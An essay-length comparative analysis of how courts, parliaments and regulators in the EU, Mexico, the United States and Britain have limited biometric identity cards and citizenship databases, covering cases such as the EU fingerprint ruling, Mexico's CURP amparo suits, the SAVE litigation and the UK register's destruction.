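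In an earlier case, the Court had similarly held that the passport regulation could not serve as a legal basis for central storage, according to EU Reporter. This also helps explain why the Court of Justice approved a design that the UN committee had condemned three years before. The EU regulation states who may take the prints, who may read them and when the office must erase its copy, whereas Mauritius had left these points unclear to the committee.

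The ruling's weakness is that the Court judged only the EU regulation, which neither provides a legal basis for national databases nor forbids them. It leaves them to national law, subject to EU data protection rules. French law can therefore put the fingerprints that EU law requires for an identity card into TES as well. The 90-day limit also has an exception for national law. Digitalcourage, the German group behind the Wiesbaden case, calls this exception a "backdoor" in *ECJ ruling* and regrets that the judges did not close it. Someone who objects to a national database has to bring a separate case against it. Mazzantini (2026) reports that police collection also follows separate rules, which require officers to have a specific reason to take a suspect's prints.

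### An invalid regulation stays in force

The man from Wiesbaden did win on one point. The Court held that the regulation was invalid because the EU had adopted it under the wrong treaty article. The EU had used an article on free movement, which lets the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, legislate together. The Court held that it should have used Article 77(3), which deals specifically with passports and identity cards. That article requires every participating government to agree, and the Parliament only gives an opinion.

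The Court nevertheless kept the regulation's effects in place until a replacement came into force, or until 31 December 2026 at the latest, because it feared that ending them immediately would harm many citizens and their security. Europeans therefore avoided the wait for cards that Kenyans faced when judges halted Maisha Namba.

The EU's highest court declared the fingerprint regulation invalid but kept its effects in place. As a result, the Wiesbaden court later held that the claimant's card had to include fingerprints, according to heise online's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court*. Other applicants also had to give theirs. One step in the EU court's judgment is uncomfortably circular. A limit on rights must have a basis in law, and the court found that this one did, noting among other things that its own judgment would maintain the regulation's effects. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider,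 Issue 109* summarises the point as an adequate legal basis "as long as it is still valid".

The judges could have kept the cards valid and let new applicants decline fingerprinting until the legislature had acted properly. But they had just found fingerprinting lawful in substance, so they had little reason to.

### The replacement of June 2025

Digitalcourage saw the new procedure as a chance to block the regulation. Two governments had voted against it in 2019, according to EDRi's *Mandatory fingerprints on IDs will be up for re-negotiation* (2024), and under Article 77(3) a single veto would now be enough.

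In July 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement that it acknowledged "essentially reproduces" the old text (*Proposal for a Council Regulation on strengthening the security of identity cards*, 2024). It did not carry out a new impact assessment. The European Parliament approved amendments in April 2025 by 377 votes to 279, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs forward their opinion to EU Council on strengthening identity cards*, but governments were free to ignore them. No government vetoed the replacement, and they adopted it on 12 June 2025, more than eighteen months before the deadline.

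The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025) keeps fingerprints compulsory but changes several other rules. Children under six and people who physically cannot give prints are exempt, and countries may also exempt children under twelve. If a biometric check fails, a trained official should examine the person and the document by hand.

- Private companies may now read the photograph on the chip to verify a card, or to verify its holder where the law requires the card. They normally need the holder's consent. The 2019 regulation had reserved both the photograph and the fingerprints for public authorities.
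- The fingerprints are still for authorities only, and officials who read them may not keep them.
- The Commission's draft said that offices should keep biometric data only until the holder collected the card, and for 90 days at most. The final text has only the 90 days.
- Member states no longer have to maintain a list of the authorities with access to the biometric data and send it to the Commission each year.

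The Commission defended the first change by citing banks and airlines. Someone who opens an account online can prove her identity more reliably with the signed photograph on her chip than with a picture of the card. This is convenient, and the company must normally delete the image after the check. But the judges had weighed the intrusion under a regulation that gave companies no access. Ending the annual list also makes it harder for outsiders to find out which authorities can read the chip.

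### How long each kind of limit lasts

Fifteen months after the ruling, the replacement law loosened the limit on who may use the photograph but kept the duty to erase the office's copy of the fingerprints almost unchanged. This is only one law, and fingerprints may simply be more politically sensitive than photographs. But there is a practical reason to expect duties to erase data to outlast limits on its use elsewhere, since a government that has erased the data must collect it again before it can put it to a new use.

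Erasure is hard to confirm, however. In October 2011 the French Council of State ruled against collecting more fingerprints than a passport needed. The practice was to stop on 1 December, and the authorities were to destroy the surplus prints of millions of passport holders. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy alleged that some of the old practices had continued after that date. In January 2012 another deputy, Urvoas (2012), asked the interior minister whether anyone had begun to destroy the prints. The parliamentary record lists his question as withdrawn. In Mauritius, too, the public had the government's assurance of erasure. A court that orders deletion would do well to name an independent inspector, as Kenya's High Court did when it put the Data Commissioner in charge of the Worldcoin deletion.

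Even so, an inspector can confirm a deletion by visiting once and checking the backups, whereas enforcing a limit on use requires someone to monitor searches for as long as the file exists. For TES, that means either trusting every future government not to build the reverse search or having a regulator who would notice if one did.

Storage limits have a weakness because cards expire. An EU identity card lasts ten years at most, except for people aged 70 or over, and each applicant for a new one gives two fingerprints again. A country that erases these fingerprints after 90 days could pass a law to keep them, if it satisfied EU data protection law. The database would then fill up within about ten years as people renewed their cards, without a special enrolment.

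## Mexico: local suspensions while the courts were being changed

In April 2022 Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a law that would have linked every mobile phone line to its owner's biometrics. In July 2025 Congress ordered a biometric register of the whole population. By then it had abolished the regulator that helped bring the 2022 case, and voters had elected a new Supreme Court, which took office that September. People who object to the new register now mostly sue one at a time, and a judge who rules in their favor can usually protect only the person who sued.

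### The phone register of 2021

A decree of April 2021 created PANAUT, a national register of mobile phone users. It would have required anyone who wanted to get or keep a phone line to hand over personal details and biometric data. In May, INAI, the independent data protection authority, and a minority of senators challenged it directly in the Supreme Court. Justice Norma Lucía Piña Hernández suspended preparations for the register in June, and a chamber of the court upheld her order by four votes to one in October, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Mexico* (2021). As a result, the database did not yet exist when the full court ruled.

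SCJN's *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y su acumulada 86/2021* (2022) accepted the aim of tracing kidnappers and extortionists who use disposable phones, but found the register unnecessary when compared with powers the police already had. Investigators can ask a judge for permission to intercept a particular line or extract the data from a particular device, and phone companies already have to keep each subscriber's name and address. The court thought interception would help about as much and do less damage to privacy overall, because it needs a judge's permission and reaches only people connected with a case. PANAUT would have covered 123 million lines, including children's, or 98 for every 100 inhabitants.

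The judges conceded that a wiretap is far more intrusive for the person whose calls the police hear. A defender of PANAUT could also argue that a register reveals a line's owner faster. The court answered that mostly by pointing to the history of a similar register, RENAUT, which Congress ordered in 2009 and repealed in 2012. The legislators who proposed the repeal reported that extortion calls had risen from about 4,400 a day to 6,400 in 2010, that between 10,000 and 50,000 entries were false, and that people were selling the whole database online for 500 pesos. Extortion may have risen for other reasons, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that registration deters it.

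The Mexican judges reviewed necessity much more strictly than the Indian majority, which had asked the petitioners to suggest a milder measure. The Mexican judges looked for alternatives in existing laws themselves. They annulled the whole decree (SCJN, 2022).

INAI had also argued that the phone register was unnecessary because the interior ministry's population registry, Renapo, already identified people. Three years later the government chose Renapo to hold the new biometric register.

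### A population code with fingerprints

Every Mexican has a CURP, an 18-character population code that schools, clinics and tax offices ask for. The reform of 16 July 2025 created a version with a photograph and fingerprints and designated it the compulsory national identity document. *Revisará Suprema Corte la CURP biométrica* (Navarrete Lezama, 2026) reports that federal agencies that already hold someone's biometrics must pass them to Renapo, the national population registry, if the person agrees. The government must also build a Unique Identity Platform that other bodies can use to check the code.

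The government said it wanted to verify identities, reduce fraud and modernise public registers, Vocero reported. It also wanted to find missing people, of whom Mexico has more than 100,000, and the reform lets officials combine information from different databases for that purpose. This is a better argument for a central database than most governments have offered. Investigators who find an unidentified body can search the register for its fingerprints, which they could not do if the prints were stored only on a lost card. But the need to search for missing people is a weak reason to require living people to have the document for ordinary paperwork.

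Enrolment offices also scan irises. The law firm CCN (2025) noted that the decree does not expressly require this, and considered any collection beyond the decree's terms improper, but several news reports describe iris scans as part of the law.

### How an amparo suit works

An amparo is a suit in which someone asks a federal judge for protection against a law or official act that violates their constitutional rights. The main case can take years, so the claimant may also ask for a suspension, the Mexican form of interim order. A provisional suspension comes within days and lasts until the judge has heard both sides. The judge may then grant a definitive suspension, which lasts until the case ends. The government can challenge either kind before a collegiate tribunal of three magistrates.

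The judge has to weigh the claimant's likely harm against the public interest, and irreversible harm counts heavily. A 2024 court order published by El Universal cites article 127 of the amparo law, which requires judges to consider a suspension without being asked if completing the act would make it impossible to restore the person's rights.

Since the nineteenth century, amparo judgments have protected only the people who sued. Judges had begun to make exceptions when granting suspensions, most famously in 2021, when they halted an electricity law for the whole industry. Congress ended this in 2024 by first amending the amparo law to forbid suspensions with general effects against a statute, then adding a similar rule to the constitution. If a judge in Mérida suspends the biometric CURP, the order therefore only stops officials from demanding the claimant's fingerprints, and they can continue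 enrolling everyone else.

Each collegiate tribunal hears appeals from its own region, so two people with the same complaint can still get opposite rulings if they live in different states. This can happen even within the capital, if their cases go to different tribunals.

### Who obtained suspensions

Judges began granting suspensions within weeks of the reform. In Mexico City, Judge Oswaldo Rivera González granted them to two citizens, Víctor Manuel Carrillo Solís and Alejandro García Lumbreras. El Cronista reported the reasoning that a court can lift a suspension if the law turns out to be valid, but people cannot take back fingerprints they have handed over. In Yucatán, a collegiate tribunal granted a suspension to a citizen whom a district judge had turned down, and a tribunal in Querétaro also issued provisional suspensions against the demand for biometrics, according to Yucatán Magazine.

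Biometric Update's *Mexico courts pause biometric CURP project over data privacy concerns* said the suspensions had halted the project in some parts of the country, which probably overstates their reach. The Yucatán order followed one person's complaint, and under the 2024 rules the tribunal had no power to stop enrolment across the state the way Kenya's High Court had stopped it nationally. El Cronista made the same mistake about another ruling in the capital, where a collegiate tribunal rejected the government's challenge to a suspension. It told readers that nobody could now be forced to give biometrics, though its other report on the ruling correctly said that the suspension protected the claimant.

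Other tribunals sided with the government. El Cronista reported that one revoked a claimant's suspension because it thought the search for missing people and the fight against phone fraud outweighed his privacy. This reasoning would be persuasive if the order had stopped the register, but it is weaker here because the order excused only one man, whose absence would hardly obstruct the search for anyone else. The magistrates may have worried that thousands of people would seek the same exemption, but that has not happened so far.

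### A new phone register

The government has meanwhile revived compulsory registration of phone lines, under guidelines from the new telecommunications regulator, the CRT. The CRT says companies must not ask for fingerprints, iris scans or the biometric CURP, according to El Imparcial's *Registro de celulares en México* (2026). A tribunal nevertheless ruled in June 2026 that one user need not give them to his phone company. López Landó's *Juez frena de forma provisional el registro de celulares y datos biométricos* (2026) reports, citing an opposition legislator in Chihuahua, that in July a federal judge provisionally excused another citizen from both registering his line and giving biometrics.

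If the CRT's rule holds, only the 2022 ruling's ban on biometrics has lasted, and the rest of PANAUT has returned. But the judges' reasoning went beyond biometrics. They had objected to collecting data from everyone with a phone, and criminals can buy stolen or falsely registered SIM cards whether or not the register contains fingerprints.

A tribunal has already unanimously revoked a definitive suspension against the new register, citing public order, El Cronista reported. In October 2026 the Supreme Court sent all amparos against the guidelines to judges who specialise in competition and telecommunications. The majority thought the cases required technical expertise. Three justices wanted ordinary administrative judges to hear them because the cases concern personal data, according to *SCJN ‘le saca la vuelta’ a amparos de celulares* (Castillo, 2026). The choice of specialist judges may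 influence how the cases are seen.

### The regulator, the judges and the amparo law

Congress abolished INAI by a constitutional amendment in December 2024, and the following March a new law moved its data protection work to the anti-corruption ministry. The government said autonomous bodies like INAI were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries. Critics replied that a minister who answers to the president would now supervise how other ministries handle personal data.

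The loss of INAI left opponents of the CURP with fewer ways to challenge it in court. INAI could challenge a statute directly before the Supreme Court, in a type of case that can void the law for everyone, and it had done so against PANAUT. By July 2025 it no longer existed. A third of the members of either chamber of Congress can bring the same kind of case, but after the 2024 elections the opposition had fewer than a third in both. The national human rights commission could still sue. Otherwise, opponents had only the amparo. INAI might not have sued again or won, but it would have been the obvious body to question why offices were scanning irises.

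The second change was the election of judges. In June 2025 voters chose all nine members of a smaller Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges, with turnout around 13 percent. The government argued that the old judiciary was corrupt and nepotistic, and that voters should have a say in choosing judges. Opponents feared that judges who owed their posts to the governing party's support would not rule against it. Some had gone to court to stop the reform, and in October 2024 a judge in Mérida granted Senator Mayuli Martínez Simón a provisional suspension, Palco Quintanarroense reported, but the election took place anyway. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone relying on a suspension, although in that case the government denied that judges could review a constitutional amendment at all.

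Tribunals have ruled both ways in the CURP cases since the new judges took office in September 2025, so the cases don't yet show that elected judges are more deferential.

Congress then amended the amparo law in October 2025. Someone who relies on a "legitimate interest", a looser form of standing than a direct personal right, now has to show a real and present injury that sets them apart from other people. The amendment also restricts suspensions, particularly in money-laundering cases. The government said rich companies had been using amparos to delay paying taxes and to unfreeze suspicious accounts. Critics said it would become harder to challenge laws that affect everybody in much the same way, as a national biometric register does.

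The CURP cases so far do not support that fear, though it is reasonable. A suit challenging a statute's mere entry into force must be filed within thirty working days, so the first wave of CURP suits should have reached the courts before the amendment. Many judges did dismiss these suits because publishing the reform had not yet harmed anyone, but Mexican judges had been using that ground long before 2025. The amendment will matter more for people who sue later, when an office refuses to serve them without the new document.

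### The case before the Supreme Court

On 23 April 2026 a collegiate tribunal in Toluca ruled by two votes to one that two families from the State of Mexico had standing to challenge the reform without waiting for an official to demand their biometrics, Navarrete Lezama reported. The government had said that the card was not compulsory and that the systems behind it were still being built. The magistrates answered that a document that the law calls compulsory, and that public bodies and companies will generally request, is compulsory in practice. They added that the legal deadlines for building the systems were upper limits and did not delay the law's entry into force. Those deadlines had in any case expired in November 2025.

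The tribunal sent the constitutional question to the Supreme Court, which admitted the appeal in June. In October the court ordered other judges to postpone rulings in amparos against the reform until it set out its own view. It counted 145 related cases, according to unomásuno's *Ordena SCJN aplazar fallos sobre CURP biométrica hasta fijar criterio* (2026).

The freeze is an ordinary way to prevent 145 contradictory judgments, and the court had this power before the election. The previous justices used it in September 2023 for suits against a law on science and technology (Ibero's *SCJN aplazó la resolución de los amparos en revisión* (2023)). They lifted that freeze in July 2025 (Ibero's *SCJN levanta aplazamiento amparos en revisión* (2025)). Critics can still say that the current freeze helps the government, which may go on enrolling people while the claimants wait. If it also lasts 22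 months, it will end in August 2028.

The new court may well be faster. Its president, Hugo Aguilar Ortiz, said it had decided 2,243 cases in ten months and had only 56 left of the 1,471 it inherited, according to Cuarto Poder's *La SCJN, a solo 56 casos de acabar con el rezago heredado* (2026). Almomento's *SCJN abate rezago, pero deja en el limbo asuntos de alto impacto* (2026) reports that prominent questions, such as abortion and recreational cannabis, were still undecided.

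A victory for the two families would also have less effect than the PANAUT ruling did. The judgment would protect only them, though lower courts would probably follow its reasoning in the postponed cases. To void the reform for everyone, the court would need a further procedure, in which Congress first gets time to amend the law and six of the nine justices must then vote to void it.

### What is compulsory in late 2026

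The biometric CURP is still compulsory under the statute, but people can generally manage without it. Vanguardia's *CURP Biométrica 2026* (2026) described enrolment as voluntary and available only in certain states, and ejecentral's *CURP Biométrica 2026* (2026) reported in July that the old code remained valid. Global Media's *¿Qué trámites están bloqueados sin la CURP Biométrica?* (2026) reported in June that since 1 February nobody could get a passport, a welfare pension or some banking services without the biometric version. The government had announced that start date but seems not to have enforced it. The northern state of Chihuahua began a pilot with six offices only on 27 July, according to Gobierno del Estado de Chihuahua's *Arranca en Chihuahua programa piloto de CURP Biométrica* (2026), so pensioners there are very unlikely to have needed the document in February.

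The number of people enrolled is uncertain. Renapo has reported 27 million biometric CURP "procedures", according to a Milenio headline, but this need not mean that 27 million people have fingerprints on file. The Gómez Palacio office handles up to 70 procedures a day, according to another Milenio headline. At that rate, a thousand offices would need about 385 working days to reach 27 million, so the total may include more than new enrolments, such as records from other agencies.

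Judges were still granting new suspensions in August 2026, when Francisco Sánchez Villegas, the Chihuahua legislator who had publicised the July phone order, won one for himself against the biometric CURP (Omnia's *Logra Francisco Sánchez suspensión contra la CURP biométrica* (2026)). The Supreme Court's order postpones final rulings, so suspensions that no tribunal has revoked should remain in force until the Court decides. They cover very few people, and everyone else has to rely on the government's assurance that the document is optional.

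## United States: a citizenship database blocked and then revived

The United States has no national biometric identity card, but in 2025 federal agencies built a similar resource by joining records they already held. An election official can now upload a whole voter roll and have the federal government check everyone's citizenship against Social Security files, which cover most Americans. A federal judge set the system aside in June 2026, and the Supreme Court let it run again three months later.

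The software compares names, birth dates and numbers, not faces or fingerprints. But it raises the same problem that worried D.Y. Chandrachud in India and Bryan Sykes in Jamaica, because the state can use a number stored in many databases to connect them. The agencies already had the data, so they did not need an enrolment drive, which people might have refused to join.

### What the 2025 overhaul added

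Congress ordered the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. For almost forty years it mainly searched the records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which now runs it. Officials normally had to enter a DHS number, such as an alien registration number, and could check only one person at a time. People born in the United States rarely have such a number, so SAVE usually could not confirm that they were citizens.

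States have used SAVE to check voters since 2005. Five of them sued the federal government in 2024 and 2025 because the old system could not properly answer most of their requests, according to Solicitor General D. John Sauer's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). Sauer represents the government before the Supreme Court.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials a way to check voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration to open its records for this purpose. DHS launched a new version of its SAVE system 58 days later. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan explains in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that the new version accepts Social Security numbers, draws on a master file that includes U.S.-born citizens, and can check many people in one upload.

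A county clerk might upload the names and birth dates of 200,000 voters with the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. DHS passes the list to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each voter's number, name and birth date match its records. It also returns a citizenship code, a place of birth and whether the person has died. Because the clerk supplied only four digits, it sends DHS the full nine-digit numbers too. The clerk gets a shorter answer, such as "U.S. Citizen". DHS keeps a file on each person checked for ten years, according to the appeal ruling in the same case, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

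If Social Security's record suggests that the voter is not a citizen, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems, provided the clerk or Social Security has the voter's DHS number. An analyst then reviews any case still unresolved. Without a DHS number, the automated search ends, and the clerk has to find the number or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

### Citizens with outdated records

Sauer told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,270. The system handled more than a million requests a day, including some about people applying for benefits.

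It is unclear how many of the 28,635 were citizens. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. If the share were the same nationally, SAVE would have wrongly flagged more than 7,000 citizens, but one county is weak evidence for a national rate. Travis County's error rate may also be higher, since some of the other flagged voters may be citizens who had not yet had to prove it.

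One well-known cause of the errors is that someone who gets a Social Security number as an immigrant and later becomes a citizen has no duty to tell Social Security. The agency warned that others who used its citizenship data for their own purposes might find it out of date. DHS wrote in internal documents that the shortfalls "could cause incomplete or false results". Naturalised citizens are therefore much more likely than others to be asked for papers.

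Texas gave flagged voters thirty days to prove their citizenship and cancelled the registrations of some who did not. One citizen lost her registration without knowing it. The state had also said it would refer people it deemed noncitizens to its attorney general for investigation if they had voted.

The government responds that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen. It says the system reports only that it could not confirm citizenship, and the state decides what to do next. But DHS's own template agreement with the states directs them to ask such voters for proof of citizenship.

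### Why the plaintiffs relied on statutes

The League of Women Voters, which encourages people to register and vote, sued in September 2025 with several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. They argued mainly that Congress had already forbidden what the agencies did. They also made a separation of powers argument under the constitution, which Sooknanan did not need to decide. They did not ask for a proportionality test. The US constitution does not mention privacy, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether the constitution restricts the sharing of personal data that agencies lawfully hold.

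The most important statute was the Privacy Act of 1974. A federal data centre proposed in the 1960s would have combined agencies' records, probably by Social Security number. Public outcry led to hearings in Congress, and the centre was never built. The Act that followed bars agencies from disclosing a person's record, even to one another, unless that person consents or a listed exception applies. One exception covers a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that plans a new use must publish a notice and give the public at least thirty days to comment.

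In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, which require agencies that compare their records by computer to have a written agreement. The amendment also says that nothing in it authorises "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information", but this clause does not itself forbid such a data bank.

These duties, like section 31 in Kenya, gave judges fairly definite questions to answer, such as whether an agency had published its notice on time. Their weakness is that Congress can override one statute with another, and a court may find that Congress already has.

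### The ruling of June 2026

In November 2025 Sooknanan refused to suspend the new SAVE while the case continued, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through it, and the plaintiffs returned with sworn statements from four citizens in Texas who had received notices or lost their registrations. By the time she ruled on the case itself, the system had been running for thirteen months.

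On 22 June 2026 she set the overhaul aside under three statutes. The first was the Social Security Act, which makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if officials obtain or maintain them under any law enacted since October 1990. The government had argued that other laws overrode this rule, but had not argued that the new SAVE complied with it.

Sooknanan also found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing records without consent and by launching the system without first publishing a notice. They published notices only that autumn, after she held a hearing on the plaintiffs' request to suspend the system. They put most of the changes into effect before anyone could comment. DHS staff had described the overhaul as "not in compliance" with the Act. Finally, she held that the agencies had acted arbitrarily, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act,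 the general law on how agencies make decisions. In her account, they had repurposed citizenship data they knew was unreliable.

DHS switched off the new features immediately. But the judge could hardly have ordered Social Security to delete the underlying records, because it needs them to pay pensions. Unlike the deletion of fingerprints in Mauritius, disconnecting two databases leaves both intact, so the government can reconnect them without collecting the data again.

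Within weeks, DHS had restored the features for four states. In November 2025, while the League's case was pending, it had settled a suit by Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio by promising them searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. On 7 July 2026 a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to keep that promise, and it complied. The League appealed. An agency could abuse such settlements by promising in one court what its opponents are challenging in another. But here the states had a real grievance about the old system, and the government opposed the Florida order.

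### The appeal court refuses a stay

The government asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, an order suspending Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal. Two of the three judges refused on 4 September.

By then the government had found two new arguments about the Social Security Act. It said the confidentiality rule did not apply because Social Security had been issuing numbers since the 1930s, before 1990. It also said SAVE disclosed no protected record because it told states only whether someone was a citizen or had died. Sooknanan had ruled before the government raised either argument, but had invited it to file a motion so that she could consider them. The government went straight to the appeals court instead.

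The two judges declined to excuse the delay and also doubted the arguments. Social Security sometimes sent DHS full numbers that DHS did not have, and the judges considered this plainly a disclosure. They thought that confirming a number as correct might well be one too.

The government's older argument relied on section 1373 of the immigration code, which Congress enacted in 1996 and part of which requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship. The D.C. Circuit replied that DHS can answer without using records that another law makes confidential. It also noted that Congress, in the same 1996 law, had expressly allowed Social Security numbers to be matched to check whether employees may work, but had written nothing similar into section 1373.

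Judge Gregory Katsas dissented. He thought the new SAVE was probably lawful and that the court should consider the late arguments.

### The Supreme Court's reasons

The government applied to the Supreme Court on 8 September, and the justices ruled six to three on 25 September. They decide such emergency applications without full briefing or oral argument, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* explains. Emergency orders often come with little or no explanation, but this time the majority issued an unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026).

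The majority accepted that the League could probably sue. Sauer had argued that any harm to voters came from the states, not from SAVE. The justices pointed to a League member in Louisiana, a naturalised citizen whom Social Security still listed as a noncitizen, and held that having to prove her citizenship again would be an injury. Sooknanan had also treated the disclosure of private data as an injury. The Supreme Court did not need to decide that, so it is still unclear whether a citizen with accurate records could sue just because the government had searched them.

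The majority based its legal argument on two other parts of section 1373. They provide that, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, no agency or official may prohibit or "in any way restrict" the sharing of information about immigration status with DHS. One also covers citizenship. The majority reasoned that if the privacy statutes still applied, Social Security officials would have to break either those statutes or section 1373. It thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that, so section 1373 probably prevails. Because the government had made this argument from the start, the majority could rule in its favor without excusing the arguments it raised late.

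Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, argued that Section 1373 bars officials and agencies from restricting sharing, but that no official is restricting anything when Congress itself restricts a disclosure by statute. The majority called this distinction "illusory" because an official who cites a statute to refuse a request is restricting the exchange.

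The majority's reading gives more effect to the word "notwithstanding", and it has some force against a plain ban on sharing citizenship data. It is less convincing on the rest of the case. Section 1373 covers information about citizenship and immigration status, but the new SAVE also gives DHS full Social Security numbers. The duty to publish a notice and wait for comments only delays sharing, though the majority would presumably say that a delay is also a restriction.

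Sauer also made an argument that could matter more in future cases. He wrote that the Privacy Act lets courts order an agency to change its conduct only in limited circumstances, and that plaintiffs cannot avoid this limit by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the Supreme Court eventually agrees, people may still be able to claim money after an unlawful disclosure, but they will find it much harder to use the Privacy Act to stop agencies from combining their databases.

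### Who bears the harm in the meantime

The majority found that the government would suffer irreparable harm without a stay. Section 1373 requires the government to answer the states' questions, and Sooknanan's order kept it from using the program it thought best for doing so. Federal law bars states from "systematically" removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but states may still investigate individuals, and the majority wanted SAVE to be available for that.

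Jackson objected that the majority had left out the harm to voters. Stella reports in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* that she compared this to putting weight on one end of a seesaw and expecting it to work. The test the majority quoted calls for weighing both sides' harms only in "close cases", which may be why the majority did not weigh them. But its view of the law was only a prediction, formed in seventeen days, and the harm to voters matters most if that prediction is wrong.

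While SAVE runs, its errors mostly harm naturalised citizens, who have to find their papers in time or risk losing their registration. Anyone who discovers the mistake too late has lost their vote in that election. While SAVE is off, states may miss some noncitizens on their rolls, and nobody can undo an ineligible vote either. The D.C. Circuit had the better answer, seeing no reason to put the risk on eligible voters when the states could return to the methods they had used for decades. Kenya's judges faced a harder choice, because halting Maisha Namba also stopped people from getting identity cards, whereas switching off the new SAVE did not prevent any citizen from voting.

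The Supreme Court had made a similar choice in June 2025. Unions and a retirees' group had won an injunction, mainly under the Privacy Act, that restricted the access of Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, to Social Security records. The Court lifted the injunction while the appeal continued, again over the objections of Jackson, Kagan and Sotomayor. It listed the factors a court must consider and said they favoured the government, but did not explain why. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (Reason, 2025) expected the Court eventually to rule against the administration on the Social Security data, but observed that such stays let the administration go ahead in the meantime.

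The plaintiffs in that case made some legal progress. Sooknanan records that in 2026 the full regional appeal court held that disclosing Social Security data resembles a recognised invasion of privacy, even if the person never learns of it. This makes it easier to sue, but it does not undo any access officials have already had.

### After the November elections

The Supreme Court's docket listed no further step in the SAVE case by 29 November 2026. The D.C. Circuit ordered a faster timetable for the appeal, but the stay lasts until that court has decided the appeal and the Supreme Court has dealt with any request for review. SAVE can therefore keep running for some time even if the League wins the appeal.

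The risk to voters has probably grown since the election. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Use Beefed-Up Citizenship Verification System* reports that Jackson found some reassurance in the 90-day rule, because it limited states to using SAVE for individual checks before November. That restriction ended with the election on 3 November, so states can again check whole rolls and remove people in bulk until the next federal election approaches.

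A 2026 executive order also told DHS to create a list of citizens for each state. In August the Supreme Court let that work go ahead in *Trump v. California* while an appeal continued. In September the Court blocked the plan to use such lists to decide who could receive an absentee ballot, according to Talking Points Memo. But NPR reports that the revived SAVE can again help DHS compile lists of adult citizens. Such lists would come close to a national population register, and officials could later use them for purposes beyond elections, including as input for software that scores people by risk. Congress has not voted to create such a register, and citizens would not have to enrol to be listed.

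## Britain, Ireland and Switzerland: checks by parliament, regulator and voters

The British Parliament voted to create a national identity register in 2006 and voted to destroy it in 2010, though no judge had ruled against the scheme. Ireland's data protection regulator and Switzerland's voters have also limited identity schemes without waiting for a court. Britain's repeal Act passed about seven months after the 2010 election, while the Irish dispute has lasted most of a decade.

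### Britain destroys its register

Tony Blair's Labour government proposed identity cards after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Parliament passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006 after what the journalist Mathieson calls a huge struggle between the Lords and the Commons. The Act provided for a card and a central database, the National Identity Register, designed to hold the fingerprints and personal details of millions of people. One purpose was to help employers check whether a job applicant could legally work in Britain, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026).

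The government had spent well over £200 million on the scheme by the general election of May 2010, but it issued fewer than 15,000 cards before the scheme ended. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both promised to scrap the cards, formed a coalition, and the UK Parliament passed their *Identity Documents Act 2010* (2010) that December. Section 3 gave the government two months to destroy all the information in the register. Under the Act, cardholders got no refund.

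In February 2011 the immigration minister, Damian Green, fed some of the last hard drives from the National Identity Register into an industrial shredder in Essex. Mathieson (2011) was among the reporters watching and described the event in *Minister destroys national identity register*. The government's news story *ID card database destroyed* says contractors had wiped about 500 drives and 100 backup tapes with magnets, shredded them and were about to burn them. A month later, in *Cancellation of the ID card scheme*, Green (2011) told Parliament that he had placed the contractors' certificates of destruction in its library, with a note on the method.

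This is much better evidence of deletion than Mauritius gave its citizens. A statute required deletion by a set deadline, the destruction covered the backups, and anyone in Parliament could read the certificates. The certificates came from firms the government had hired, and no independent inspector looked for other copies. But ministers who had campaigned against the register had little reason to keep it, and 15,000 records from a population of more than 60 million would have been of little use.

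The small number of cards also made the repeal easy. Nobody needed one to draw a pension or start a job, and holders could go back to using their passports. British opponents of the scheme won their election when it had a budget and a law but hardly any users.

The repeal left identity cards for people from outside the European Economic Area in place. SecureIDNews' *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011) reported that Green said he opposed cards for citizens on principle, not to save money, but still supported biometric residence permits because they helped their holders find work. One argument for treating the two groups differently is that foreign residents have to prove a permission that citizens do not need. However, many foreign residents could not vote in the election that led to the repeal. The Act also kept some powers over citizens by re-enacting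 the rules that let officials obtain data to verify passport applications, and the government continued to hold passport photographs.

No British Parliament can bind a later one, so any government with a majority could legislate for a new register, but it would have to collect everyone's fingerprints from scratch. When Labour returned to the idea in 2025, it did not ask for fingerprints.

### The digital identity plan of 2025

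In September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital ID that people would need to prove their right to work. Law Gazette called it a revival of Blair's scheme, although nobody would have to carry the new ID or produce it in the street. According to Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026), a person's phone would hold their name, date of birth, nationality or residency status, and a photograph. The requirement would apply to both citizens and foreigners by the end of the Parliament, in July 2029 at the latest, but not to retired people or others not looking for work.

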